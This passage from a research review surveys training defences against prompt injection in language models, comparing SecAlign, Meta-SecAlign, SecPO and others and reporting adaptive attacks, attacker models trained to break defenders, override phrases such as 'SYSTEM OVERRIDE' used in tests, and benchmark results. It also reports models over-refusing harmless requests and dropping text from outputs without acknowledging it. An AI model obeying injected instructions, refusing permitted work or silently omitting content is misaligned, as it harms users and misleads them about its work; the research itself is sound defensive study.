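| Varied | text-davinci-003 | 15.5% | 68.1% | 3.4% |
| Varied | GPT-5 | 57.7% | 67.3% | 36.2% |
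| Varied | The model itself | 84.5% | 67.6% | 4.0% |

GPT-5 is much stronger than Llama-3.3-70B, but training on its answers left the model far easier to attack, possibly because the training mostly taught it to imitate another style. The third row also shows that exam questions are a poor way to detect damage. The model trained on text-davinci-003's answers scored slightly higher on the exam than the undefended model but completed only about a quarter as many AgentDojo tasks.

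The exams may miss such damage partly because they present questions as plain text, without the chat format that separates trusted messages from untrusted data. The defence operates in that format, so the exams don't test how a model trained to distrust the untrusted part handles ordinary content there.

#### Results on ordinary tasks and attacks

The full comparison covers eight tests of utility and six of security. These are most of them:

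| Test | Undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 86.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.0% | 46.0% | 48.0% |
| AlpacaEval2 (wins against GPT-4 Turbo) | 44.2% | 38.7% | 44.7% |
| SEP (wins against Llama-3-8B) | 62.1% | 51.6% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo (tasks with tools) | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| WASP (web navigation) | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% |
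| Attack success on SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| Attack success on InjecAgent (simulated tool calls) | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |

SecAlign's perfect security on AgentDojo means little, because an agent that completes 6% of its tasks rarely does anything an attacker could exploit. Meta-SecAlign is slightly less secure on the benchmark but can do the tasks.

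The undefended Llama-3.3-70B often failed to produce a usable tool call, or kept repeating calls. The training happened to remove both habits, for reasons the developers couldn't establish, and this explains the rise of nearly 25 points on AgentDojo. Three other models did slightly worse on AgentDojo after the same training, so the gain isn't a general benefit of security. Qwen3.6-27B fell from 89.7% to 87.6%, Llama-4-Scout from 56.7% to 54.6% and Qwen3-4B from 43.3% to 42.3%. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so each of these models lost only one or two. The drop on WASP is one task out of 37.

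None of these differences means much by itself, but the pattern across models is more informative. On GPQA Diamond, the score fell by two or three points for four of the study's five models and stayed the same for the fifth. The largest loss on any utility test was 3.1 points. So the training probably lowers performance, but by an amount close to the limit of what such tests can detect.

These results fit the prediction that, on tasks where the label determines what to do, some training methods lose utility while others achieve the same security and avoid most of that loss. Changing the training data removed the 53-point drop on AgentDojo that had looked like a tradeoff.

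#### Adjusting the strength of the defence

Meta-SecAlign stores what the model learns in a small set of added weights, which makes it possible to turn the defence up or down without retraining. If W is a table of the model's original weights, the defended model uses

W + (α/r) · BA

where B and A are two much smaller tables that training fills in, and r is a fixed number that sets their size. Training uses α = 8. Setting α to 0 restores the undefended model, and values in between give a partial defence.

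Raising α from 0 to 8 seems to improve security with almost no loss of utility. Average attack success falls from about 38% to 1%, while average utility falls from 74.7% to 74.2%. These averages combine the published scores, weighting each test by its number of cases, as the developers do in their own plot.

However, the average is a poor measure of performance on agent tasks, because AgentDojo and WASP together contain 134 of the 42,919 cases, or 0.3% of the weight. If the AgentDojo score fell from 59.8% to 6.2%, as it did under SecAlign, and nothing else changed, average utility would drop by 0.12 points. A fairer average gives each test equal weight and leaves out AgentDojo, which had an unexplained gain. The loss is then about one point, which is still small.

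### Building the trust label into the model

Markers at the start and end of a passage show where untrusted text begins and ends, but the model has to keep track of them over thousands of words. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (ISE, 2024) labels every word instead. It learns one list of numbers for each of four ranks and adds the matching list to the numbers that represent each word, so the same word has different numbers in a web page than in a user's request. ASIDE serves the same purpose by rotating the numbers for untrusted text, which is a fixed change rather than a learned one. It hardly changed most models' utility.

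Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, measured what ISE contributes. Their hierarchy has five ranks: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for the individual user, the user's message, and data from tools. Any two ranks can conflict, which makes ten kinds of conflict. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on preference pairs for all ten kinds, plus about 2,000 preference pairs with harmless instructions that the model should follow.

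They also changed the DPO loss so that some violations count for more. If we write G for the expression in square brackets in the SecAlign loss, theirs is

−log σ(β · G − δ)

where δ is a margin that depends on the two ranks in conflict. In the simpler version, δ is 0.3 times the number of ranks between them. The other version multiplies this by the number of ranks below the higher source. An attack from tool data on the platform's rules then has a margin of 0.3 × 4 × 4 = 4.8, and one on the user's message has a margin of 0.3 × 1 × 1 = 0.3. With β = 0.1, the loss pushes G towards at least 48 in the first case and 3 in the second.

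To measure over-refusal, they replaced the conflicting text in the test prompts with compatible text and counted how often the model still refused:

| Training | Conflicts resolved correctly | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 4.4% |
| Ordinary DPO | 81.4% | 12.0% |
| Margin based on distance | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| The same, without ISE | 67.7% | 57.6% |
| Margin based on distance and rank | 83.8% | 5.7% |

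Removing ISE lowered accuracy on conflicts by only about four points, but the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. Bolliger and Jäger conclude that ISE mainly shifts the model's threshold for refusing. Their explanation is that without ISE, the model can detect the markers around a passage but can't connect the passage to a rank, so it defaults to refusing anything with that structure.

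A test that measured only how often a model obeys the attacker would miss this, because the model without ISE followed the lower-ranked instruction least often and so would look the most secure.

In the last row, the new margin resolves more conflicts than ordinary DPO with less than half the over-refusal, so ordinary DPO was not at a limit where one could improve only if the other got worse. Bolliger and Jäger say the new margin also beats the distance-based margin on both measures, but in that comparison accuracy rises by 12 points and over-refusal rises from 2.4% to 5.7%, which is a tradeoff. They trained one 8-billion-parameter model once per setting, so differences of a few points may be chance. A jump from 2.4% to 57.6% is much less likely to be chance, though a single training run can go wrong.

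### Weak attacks make a defence look cheap

Chen and colleagues generated all of SecAlign's injections before training began, by joining pieces of text, because searching for an attack with GCG takes more than half an hour per example. Meta-SecAlign uses the same approach. Adversarial training for images searches for the most damaging attack on the current model, but these two methods never train the model on attacks adapted to what it has learned.

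Training image classifiers to resist weak attacks reduces their standard accuracy only slightly. The CIFAR-10 networks of Tsipras and colleagues lost much less standard accuracy when trained against weak attacks than against strong ones, so someone who tested only weak attacks would have concluded that robustness has very little effect on accuracy.

The language models may be in the same position. In its developers' tests, StruQ reduced utility by about a point at most, but the GCG attack still succeeded more than half the time. GCG also still succeeds against Meta-SecAlign's 70-billion-parameter model in 47% of cases. Neither defense is robust to strong attacks, so these results don't show how much utility a model would lose by becoming robust to them.

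Stronger security would not necessarily reduce utility more. Meta-SecAlign resists GCG somewhat better than SecAlign and is also more useful. But SecAlign's examples had flaws that hurt utility without adding security, so there was room to improve both. Once those flaws are gone, further gains in security may or may not reduce utility, and we can't tell which from a recipe that trains only on fixed attacks.

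## Does the cost grow when the training attacks adapt to the model?

In most experiments so far, the loss of helpfulness hasn't grown much. Models trained on strong attacks, refined by repeated testing against a model, resist injections far better than models trained on simple fixed attacks, and usually do about as well on ordinary tasks. The main exception is an OpenAI model that kept its exam scores but got worse at everyday conversation. Image classifiers, by contrast, lost more standard accuracy as their training attacks got stronger. The language models still fail against some adaptive attacks, and the tests mostly involve tasks where the model should ignore planted text.

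### Defences that passed only fixed tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates close to zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

In every automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes some text, runs the defended model on it, scores how close the result came to the attacker's goal, and uses the score to choose what to try next. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

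Meta-SecAlign, which was trained on injections fixed in advance, had an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96% against the adaptive search. StruQ failed in every case Nasr and colleagues tested. They compare these results with the history of image classifiers, where training on precomputed attacks also failed. Only generating new attacks inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did, made classifiers meaningfully robust, and only to the kinds of attack used in training.

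That remedy is harder to apply to text. For photographs, a simple program quickly finds more damaging changes than any person could. For text, the GCG attack with its usual settings makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in all, to produce one short string. People also still find attacks that programs miss. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. That comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, but it suggests that a model trained against an automated attacker may remain vulnerable to attacks that people invent.

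### IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues retrained GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, with an attacker in the training loop. Each training task has a trusted message containing a rule, an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the answer. The rule might be to reply in a certain data format, to include the word "kiwi" or never to reveal a PIN. The attacker can write only in the empty slot. The rule alone therefore determines which answers are right, and the same program can grade them whatever the attacker writes.

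The tasks are deliberately easy. Otherwise an attacker could win by making a task harder, for example by turning a small counting problem into one with thousands of words. The training would then penalise bad counting instead of disobedience. Guo and colleagues used programs as graders because AI judges make mistakes that a model can learn to exploit. In one of their examples, the system message allowed only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and a lower-ranked message asked for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the AI judge scored this as a win for the attacker.

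Training repeats three steps:

1. An attacker model without safety guardrails reads the trusted message and drafts a lower-ranked message meant to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule.
2. It tests the draft on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, sees whether the answer passed, and revises the draft until it stops or runs out of attempts.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers the final draft several times. The program grades the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the ones that passed more likely.

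The first two steps correspond to the inner search in Mądry and colleagues' contest, and the third to the outer adjustment. The attacker model doesn't learn during training, but its attacks get harder to resist because it tests them on a model that keeps improving.

Guo and colleagues also mixed in a few ordinary tasks, such as writing and using tools, along with their tasks against over-refusal. In the over-refusal tasks, the attacker rewords a harmless request to look forbidden, and the model fails if it refuses.

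Retraining raised average robustness on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues then paid 127 people to attack the models, letting them revise their text after each attempt. The bounty was usually $510 for each combination of model and task type, shared among those who succeeded. The attackers broke the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the retrained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts per task on the retrained one (52 on average, compared with 33). However, when Guo and colleagues trained an attacker specifically against the retrained model, the attacker's success rate started low but climbed throughout its training.

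The effects on helpfulness were mixed:

| Test (higher is better) | GPT-5-Mini | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding over-refusal, tasks like those in training | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Avoiding over-refusal, TensorTrust (from an online game) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat answers, wins against OpenAI's o1 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
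| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

OpenAI's website presents these results under the heading "No capability regressions", which is fair for the two exams but not for the last two rows. The chat test uses private questions chosen to resemble valuable ChatGPT requests, so it is probably closer than the exams to what users care about. The preference score measures whether the style of the answers suits users.

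These losses may have come from the retraining tasks rather than from learning to resist attacks. Retraining a finished model on thousands of short rule-following tasks could change its style even without attacks. Guo and colleagues don't report results for a second model retrained on the same tasks with harmless text in the empty slot, which they would need to separate the two effects.

### Leaving out the tasks against over-refusal

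Guo and colleagues did test how much the mixture of training tasks matters. They retrained the model without the tasks against over-refusal, and then on only the two harder kinds of task, which combine several rules or require a strictly formatted answer about the contents of a message:

| Training tasks | Robustness | Avoiding over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
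| Without the tasks against over-refusal | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Only the two harder kinds | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

The last two columns come from safety-sensitive conversations, including requests that could be innocent or harmful, so this "helpfulness" does not measure general usefulness.

Training without the tasks that discourage over-refusal raised robustness by 0.016 but lowered helpfulness by 0.16, ten times as much. Some of the extra robustness may be refusal, since a model that declines to answer can't reveal a PIN. The model trained without these tasks would rank first of the three on robustness and safety alone, but it was the least helpful.

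This is a tradeoff between two mixtures of training data, but it doesn't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable. The model trained on only the harder tasks was less robust than the one trained on everything, and it also refused more harmless requests. The undefended GPT-5-Mini averages 0.85 on the two over-refusal tests in the earlier table, so the model trained on everything does better on both robustness and over-refusal. However, all of the improvement in over-refusal comes from the test that resembles the training tasks, and the TensorTrust score barely changed.

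### Training the attacker as well

Guo and colleagues ended by asking what would happen if the attacker learned too. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *GPT-Red*, training the attacker with about as much computation as the company's recent GPT-5 models used for reinforcement learning. The attacker, GPT-Red, can edit one tool result or a few unprotected files, and it earns a reward when the edit makes a defending model carry out the attack's goal. The defending models train at the same time. Their reward depends on both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task, so a model that resists by refusing to work loses part of the reward.

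In smaller experiments on IH-Challenge tasks, models trained against an attacker that learned became more robust than models trained against a frozen one. An attacker trained against a single model tended to settle on one narrow style of attack, so Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red against many models.

An adaptive attacker might learn some attacks that could cause over-refusal when the model trains on them. In one example, the system message bans emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asks for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program counts as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often use such ambiguous cases. A model that trained on many of them might learn to refuse people who write in Chinese. Adversarial training for images has the same problem when an attack changes what a picture shows but the training keeps the old label.

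OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task they had left out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best one. In a separate exercise based on a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against it less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of direct attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning, the kind Ye and colleagues studied, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues say they measured over-refusal, but the main text gives no results for it, so we can't tell from these gains whether GPT-5.6 became less helpful.

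OpenAI later added prompt-injection results to GPT-5.6's system card, its report on the model's safety tests. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), the Sol version failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks from GPT-Red. Attacks through tools and outside content succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two other versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no figure. It also reports fewer unnecessary refusals, but in the context of potentially harmful requests rather than injections.

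### Why DPO holds a model back

OpenAI's experiments change many things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of stronger attacks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides more controlled comparisons on open models. The researchers changed the training loss and the strength of the attacks in Meta-SecAlign.

Meta-SecAlign's DPO loss compares the model in training, π, with the undefended model, π₀. Let x be a clean input and x′ the same input with an injection added. Under standard assumptions, minimising the DPO loss is equivalent to maximising the average of

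r(x′, y) − β · KL( π(·|x′) ‖ π₀(·|x′) )

where r is a reward for secure answers y, and KL measures how much the two models' ranges of answers differ. The second term is there to preserve utility by keeping the model close to its starting point. But on an injected input, the starting point is a model that obeys the injection, so the term also pulls the model back towards obeying.

Chen and colleagues replace this reference with an imaginary ideal model, π*, which meets two requirements:

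- Security: an injection makes no difference to its answers, so π*(y|x′) = π*(y|x).
- Utility: on clean inputs it answers like the undefended model, so π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x).

Together these give π*(y|x′) = π₀(y|x). Nobody has such a model, but during training the developers can still find out how it would answer. They created x′ by adding an injection to x, so they only have to run the undefended model on x. The new loss then follows in four steps:

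1. With π₀(·|x) as the reference, the model that maximises the objective is π(y|x′) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x′, y)/β) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving for the reward gives r(x′, y) = β · log(π(y|x′) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z.
3. Subtracting the reward of the rejected answer y⁻ from that of the preferred answer y⁺ cancels Z.
4. A common model of preferences sets the probability of preferring y⁺ to σ(r(x′, y⁺) − r(x′, y⁻)). Taking the negative logarithm of that probability gives the SecPO loss:

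−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x′) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x′) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

SecPO differs from DPO only in that the undefended model is given the clean input. Suppose the undefended model makes the attacker's answer e⁸⁰ times as likely as the right one when the injection is present, and the right answer e²⁸⁰ times as likely as the attacker's when it is absent. With β = 0.1, the DPO loss drops to about 0.007 once training has shifted the odds toward the right answer by a factor of e⁵⁰. There is then almost no loss left to reduce, even though the attacker's answer is still e³⁰ times as likely as the right one. The SecPO loss at the same point is 31, and it doesn't reach 0.007 until the right answer is e³³⁰ times as likely as the attacker's.

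For any single example, the DPO and SecPO losses adjust the model in the same direction, but SecPO gives more weight to examples where the injection strongly affects the undefended model. At the point just described, SecPO's weight is about 150 times as large as DPO's. In training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, DPO lowered the log probability of the rejected answers to about −400, and SecPO lowered it to about −700.

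The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any behaviour, and preferences that follow the formula in step 4. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training pairs may not follow that formula, so the evidence for the loss has to come from the experiments.

### Training on the best of 240 attempts

The second change was to train on stronger attacks. For each training example, an attacker language model writes eight versions of the injection. The current version of the model in training responds to each, and another language model scores how far each response followed the injection. The attacker uses the scores and comments to revise its injections. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model in training is trained on the most successful version.

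This took 18 hours on 16 high-end chips for Llama-3.1-8B. For the larger Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the attacks they had stored from the Llama run. The larger model therefore trained on strong attacks, but not on ones adapted to it. Its results on nine utility benchmarks and two adaptive attacks were:

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 84.8% | 83.9% | 84.6% |
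| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 81.3% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| Minerva Math (harder mathematics) | 96.1% | 94.8% | 95.8% |
| AlpacaEval2 (wins against GPT-4o) | 80.6% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| SEP (wins against Llama-3-8B) | 93.0% | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| AgentDojo (tasks with tools) | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn (tasks that require replanning) | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
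| DTaP (agent tasks, measured under attack) | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| Adaptive attack success on AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive attack success on SEP | 100% | 93.7% | 13.3% |

In both adaptive tests, the attacker had up to 800 attempts per case and succeeded on a case if any attempt worked. The AgentDojo test has only 80 cases, so 8.8% means seven successes, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 17%. The difference from Meta-SecAlign is still far too large to be due to chance.

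SecPO scored 0.2 to 0.9 points lower than the undefended model on each of the four science and mathematics tests. Losses that small could be chance, and on Llama two of the four scores went up. Any real loss of utility on these tasks is about as small as the loss from Meta-SecAlign, which was much less secure.

### Stronger attacks with everything else unchanged

The most direct test of whether stronger training attacks reduce utility uses SecOPD, a related method for models that reason before answering. Chen and colleagues used it to train Qwen3.6-27B twice, on datasets that differed only in their injections. Replacing simple attacks with the stored ones lowered the success rate of an adaptive attack on SEP from 86.7% to 34.4%, and that of attacks on DTaP from 48.4% to 15.5%. None of the six utility scores fell by more than one point, and the utility score on DTaP rose by almost four.

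Their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, where the attacks did adapt to the model in training, separate the effect of the attacks from that of the loss:

| Training | Average of six utility tests | AlpacaEval2 | Adaptive attack success on SEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 23.7% | 100% |
| DPO, fixed attacks (Meta-SecAlign) | 47.3% | 24.0% | 89.1% |
| DPO, adaptive attacks | 47.1% | 19.4% | 29.2% |
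| SecPO, adaptive attacks | 47.5% | 23.7% | 12.3% |

With the DPO loss, switching to adaptive attacks lowered the AlpacaEval2 score by 4.6 points. Changing the loss recovered nearly all of those points and made the model more secure, so most of the drop wasn't necessary for better security. The drop didn't occur on Qwen3.6-27B, so it may also have been partly due to chance.

Another variant produced a much clearer tradeoff. Searching for words is slow, so Chen and colleagues tried altering the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model. They added ten adjustable lists to each injection and spent either five or ten steps making them more damaging:

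| Position of the added lists | Exam score (MMLU-Pro), five steps | Exam score, ten steps | Attack success on SEP, five steps | Attack success, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered through the injection | 45.3% | 40.4% | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Between sentences | 45.2% | 25.9% | 3.3% | 2.2% |
| At the end | 46.7% | 38.9% | 4.4% | 2.2% |

In all three positions, stronger training attacks made the model more secure against fixed attacks and worse at exams. But ordinary Meta-SecAlign training beats every ten-step version on both measures, with 46.7% on the exam and 1.8% attack success, so the tradeoff within this method doesn't show that security and utility conflict in general. The damage may occur because the altered lists don't correspond to any real words, so the model learns to cope with inputs that no attacker could send as text.

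These comparisons suggest that training against stronger text attacks doesn't have to reduce utility on tasks where the trusted text determines the right response. This matches the prediction from the comparison with image classifiers. Utility might still fall at higher levels of security. The injections that still succeed against Qwen3.6-27B after SecPO often present an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP, the model also completed the user's task. A model that learned to reject every action presented as a necessary step might also reject steps the task really requires.

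### Commercial models on the same tests

Chen and colleagues ran some of the same tests on commercial models, which gives an outside check on companies' own figures:

| Model | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn tasks completed | DTaP tasks completed under attack | Attack success on DTaP | Adaptive attack success on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO | 90.7% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 7.6% | 8.8% |
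| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 83.3% | 71.2% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.8% | 70.0% | 58.2% | 2.2% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.9% | – | – | – | 90.0% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was the most secure model on DTaP and completed the fewest tasks. Chen and colleagues inspected its failures on AgentDyn and found that unnecessary refusals were a substantial cause. By contrast, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro completed nearly all the AgentDojo tasks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it in 90% of cases.

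That pattern across companies' models resembles a tradeoff, but the models differ in much more than their security training. Claude Opus 5 has no undefended version to compare it with, so its refusals may have a cause other than security training. The software around the models also varied between tests. And on DTaP, the much smaller Qwen model with SecPO was more secure and more useful than GPT-5.5. Google and OpenAI have since released newer models.

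### What SecPO counts as a correct answer

SecPO's good results depend on two assumptions about the task. The software must identify untrusted text for the model, and that text must contain no instructions that the model should follow. The second assumption excludes the wiki page whose steps a user wants carried out. The model can still use facts from untrusted text. In one AgentDyn task, the user wants the model to replace a pair of shoes if their rating is below 4.0. The defended model looked up the rating, found it was 3.2, and bought a better-rated pair within the user's budget.

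The training target is also wrong for some tasks. It is the answer the undefended model would give if the injection weren't there. That is correct for a question about when a meeting starts, but in a translation, the training rewards the model for leaving out a sentence. None of the nine utility benchmarks would detect this, because none of them scores whether a model keeps instruction-like text that the task needs. Chen and colleagues describe their results as progress on disregarding injected text. They suggest that different training data could teach a model to process such text without obeying it, and they regard following only instructions the user has authorised as an open problem.

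## What is lost when the untrusted text has to be used?

Models trained to resist injections often leave out instruction-like text that the task requires, such as a sentence they should translate. This loss seems avoidable, because further training taught one small model to keep most of the missing text without obeying more of it. The evidence is less clear for agents that have to act on what they read in emails and web pages.

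### Separating three behaviours

SecFid, a set of tests by Hermon and colleagues, can show whether a model obeyed a passage, kept it as part of the text or dropped it. In the university-listing task, this depends on the wording of the inserted text. If that text were "Just respond with the word injected", a model that kept it and one that dropped it would produce the same list. The question about Stanford avoids this problem because it names another university.

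All 1,168 cases in SecFid separate the behaviours in this way. The model has to list names, count them, translate a text or make a small edit to a document without changing the rest. The inserted text is always a question with a distinctive answer, and in two-thirds of cases it comes with a phrase typical of attacks, such as "SYSTEM OVERRIDE".

A program decides whether the model obeyed by looking for the distinctive answer. It checks separately whether the model kept the inserted text. For translations and edits, it compares the output with two reference versions, one with the inserted text and one without, and picks the closer one. A person who labelled 99 of the translations agreed with the program on 90% of them.

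### What the fidelity score leaves out

Among the 48 configurations that Hermon and colleagues tested, the undefended Llama-3.3-70B had the highest fidelity. The two most secure were Meta-SecAlign models, which the paper calls SecAlign. The larger one, trained from the same Llama, scored 51.5 points higher on security than the undefended model and 25.5 points lower on fidelity.

That looks like a steep tradeoff, but part of it comes from how the score works. Fidelity falls only when a model drops the inserted text. An answer that says "California" and nothing else doesn't lower it, although the user gets no list at all. The separate outcomes for Llama-3.3-70B give a better idea of what the security training changed:

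| Task | Undefended: obeyed | Dropped | Kept | Meta-SecAlign: obeyed | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing names | 32.6% | 0.0% | 65.8% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 89.0% |
| Counting names | 39.4% | 1.3% | 57.0% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 88.3% |
| Translation | 70.5% | 4.3% | 56.8% | 2.2% | 46.4% | 53.6% |
| Editing | 70.3% | 9.2% | 47.6% | 0.7% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| All tasks | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

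Some rows add up to more than 100% because a model can translate a question and also answer it. The correct behaviour is to keep the text without obeying it. The undefended model did this in at most 47.8% of cases, because it obeyed the text in the rest. Meta-SecAlign did it in at least 69.4%, and it also does better on each of the four tasks by the same calculation. Of the roughly 340 passages that Meta-SecAlign dropped, the undefended model had obeyed 261 and might have handled the other 80 or so correctly. For most of the dropped passages, then, the training replaced one mistake with another.

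Dropping nearly half of the inserted sentences is still a serious fault in a translator. Some of the editing failures are more debatable. One document, the conclusion of a machine-learning paper, ends with the question "Who created the Star Wars film franchise?", which a human editor might well delete or ask about.

Models also drop text more often when it contains an attack phrase. Averaged over all 48 configurations, they dropped 10.7% of plain questions and 27.8% of questions that came with an order to ignore earlier instructions. A user who wants a phishing email translated for a police report could run into this problem.

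### Larger models and more reasoning

Larger models were not consistently better on both measures. From the smallest to the largest of three Claude models, security rose from 69.3% to 85.2% while fidelity fell from 77.3% to 67.7%. From 8 to 70 billion parameters, Llama gained about four points of fidelity and lost three of security. Google's Gemma 3 improved slightly on both. These comparisons are weak evidence about the effect of size itself, because companies may train their larger models differently.

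Letting a model reason before it answers had a more useful effect. Compared with little or no reasoning, a high reasoning setting raised security by an average of 12.6 points and lowered fidelity by only 0.9. The share of cases in which models kept the text rose by 10.6 points. At GPT-5.4's highest setting, security rose from 74.0% to 94.9% and fidelity from 83.2% to 84.6%.

Hermon and colleagues point out that reasoning doesn't remove the tradeoff, which is true of the overall scores. But in translation, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning came close to avoiding it, keeping the inserted text in 94.6% of cases and obeying it in 3.6%. It still had trouble with editing, where reasoning cut obedience from 46.2% to 17.2% but doubled the share of dropped passages, from 23.1% to 46.2%. If the tradeoff applied to all uses of untrusted text, it would have appeared in translation too.

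### Defences with similar security

SecFid also reveals differences between defences that look equally good in ordinary security tests. DefensiveTokens, for example, protects a model by placing a few special tokens before its input. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B with four defences:

| Defence | Obeyed | Dropped | Kept | Refused, garbled or off-task | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
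| None | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% | 5.5% | 92.3% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% | 13.6% | 79.7% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% | 31.5% | 75.3% |
| DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% | 8.0% | 46.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% | 6.7% | 73.9% |

DefensiveTokens dropped twice as much text as Meta-SecAlign, although their attack success rates differ by only about one point. Hermon and colleagues examined the 574 cases in which the undefended model had obeyed the injected instruction. Meta-SecAlign used the text correctly in 54.0% of these cases and dropped it in 36.6%, while DefensiveTokens used it correctly in 26.8% and dropped it in 60.3%. Since Meta-SecAlign was better on both counts, security did not require DefensiveTokens to drop as much text as it did.

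ASIDE scored slightly higher on fidelity than Meta-SecAlign but kept far less of the text. Nearly a third of ASIDE's outputs matched neither reference, and the fidelity score doesn't count those as failures.

### Dropping text without saying so

Hermon and colleagues adapted 252 simulated agent tasks in which the inserted text arrives in a tool result. The agent might have to copy a paragraph exactly, count the bullet points in a document or write a message based on it. They also recorded whether the agent acknowledged leaving something out:

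| Model | Security | Fidelity | Cases with dropped text | Dropped without acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72.6% | 69 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 67.1% | 83 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 53.2% | 118 | 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.2% | 44.0% | 141 | 41 |
| The same with Meta-SecAlign | 98.0% | 31.7% | 172 | 122 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.4% | 40.9% | 149 | 55 |
| The same with Meta-SecAlign | 94.0% | 37.3% | 158 | 66 |

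The commercial models beat the undefended Llama models on both measures, so the table as a whole doesn't show a tradeoff curve. The comparison of each Llama model with its defended version is more worrying. With Meta-SecAlign, the larger model kept the inserted text in 40 cases instead of 51, although the smaller model improved from 56 to 69.

The last column may matter more to users than the fidelity score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped a lot of text but acknowledged it every time, so a user who needed the passage could ask for it. In 122 of 172 cases, the larger Meta-SecAlign model gave no sign that it had dropped anything. Under Hermon and colleagues' cost rule, a payments agent may be right to drop a suspicious line, but the user still needs to know that something is missing.

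### Training a model to keep the text

Training against injections usually rewards a model for leaving a planted sentence out of a translation. Hermon and colleagues tried to correct this in the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model with a second round of preference training. They ranked answers that kept the planted text above answers that dropped it, and both above answers that obeyed it. In the university example, the model learns to prefer the list with Stanford to the list without it, and either list to "California".

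They first made 1,508 pairs from the reference answers for 754 training cases. In each case, they paired the answer that keeps the text with the one that drops it, and also with the one that obeys it. Reference answers are often terse, so they made another 1,386 pairs from the model's own answers. If the model had kept the text, they marked its answer as preferred. If it had dropped the text, they ranked its answer below the reference answer that keeps the text and above the one that obeys it.

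The training used listing, counting and translation, but no editing. The researchers then tested the model on 141 new cases of the three trained tasks and on all 273 editing cases:

| Test | Model | Obeyed | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tasks, new cases | Meta-SecAlign | 0.0% | 17.7% | 73.8% |
| Trained tasks, new cases | After fidelity training | 0.0% | 9.2% | 83.0% |
| Editing | Meta-SecAlign | 1.1% | 53.5% | 43.2% |
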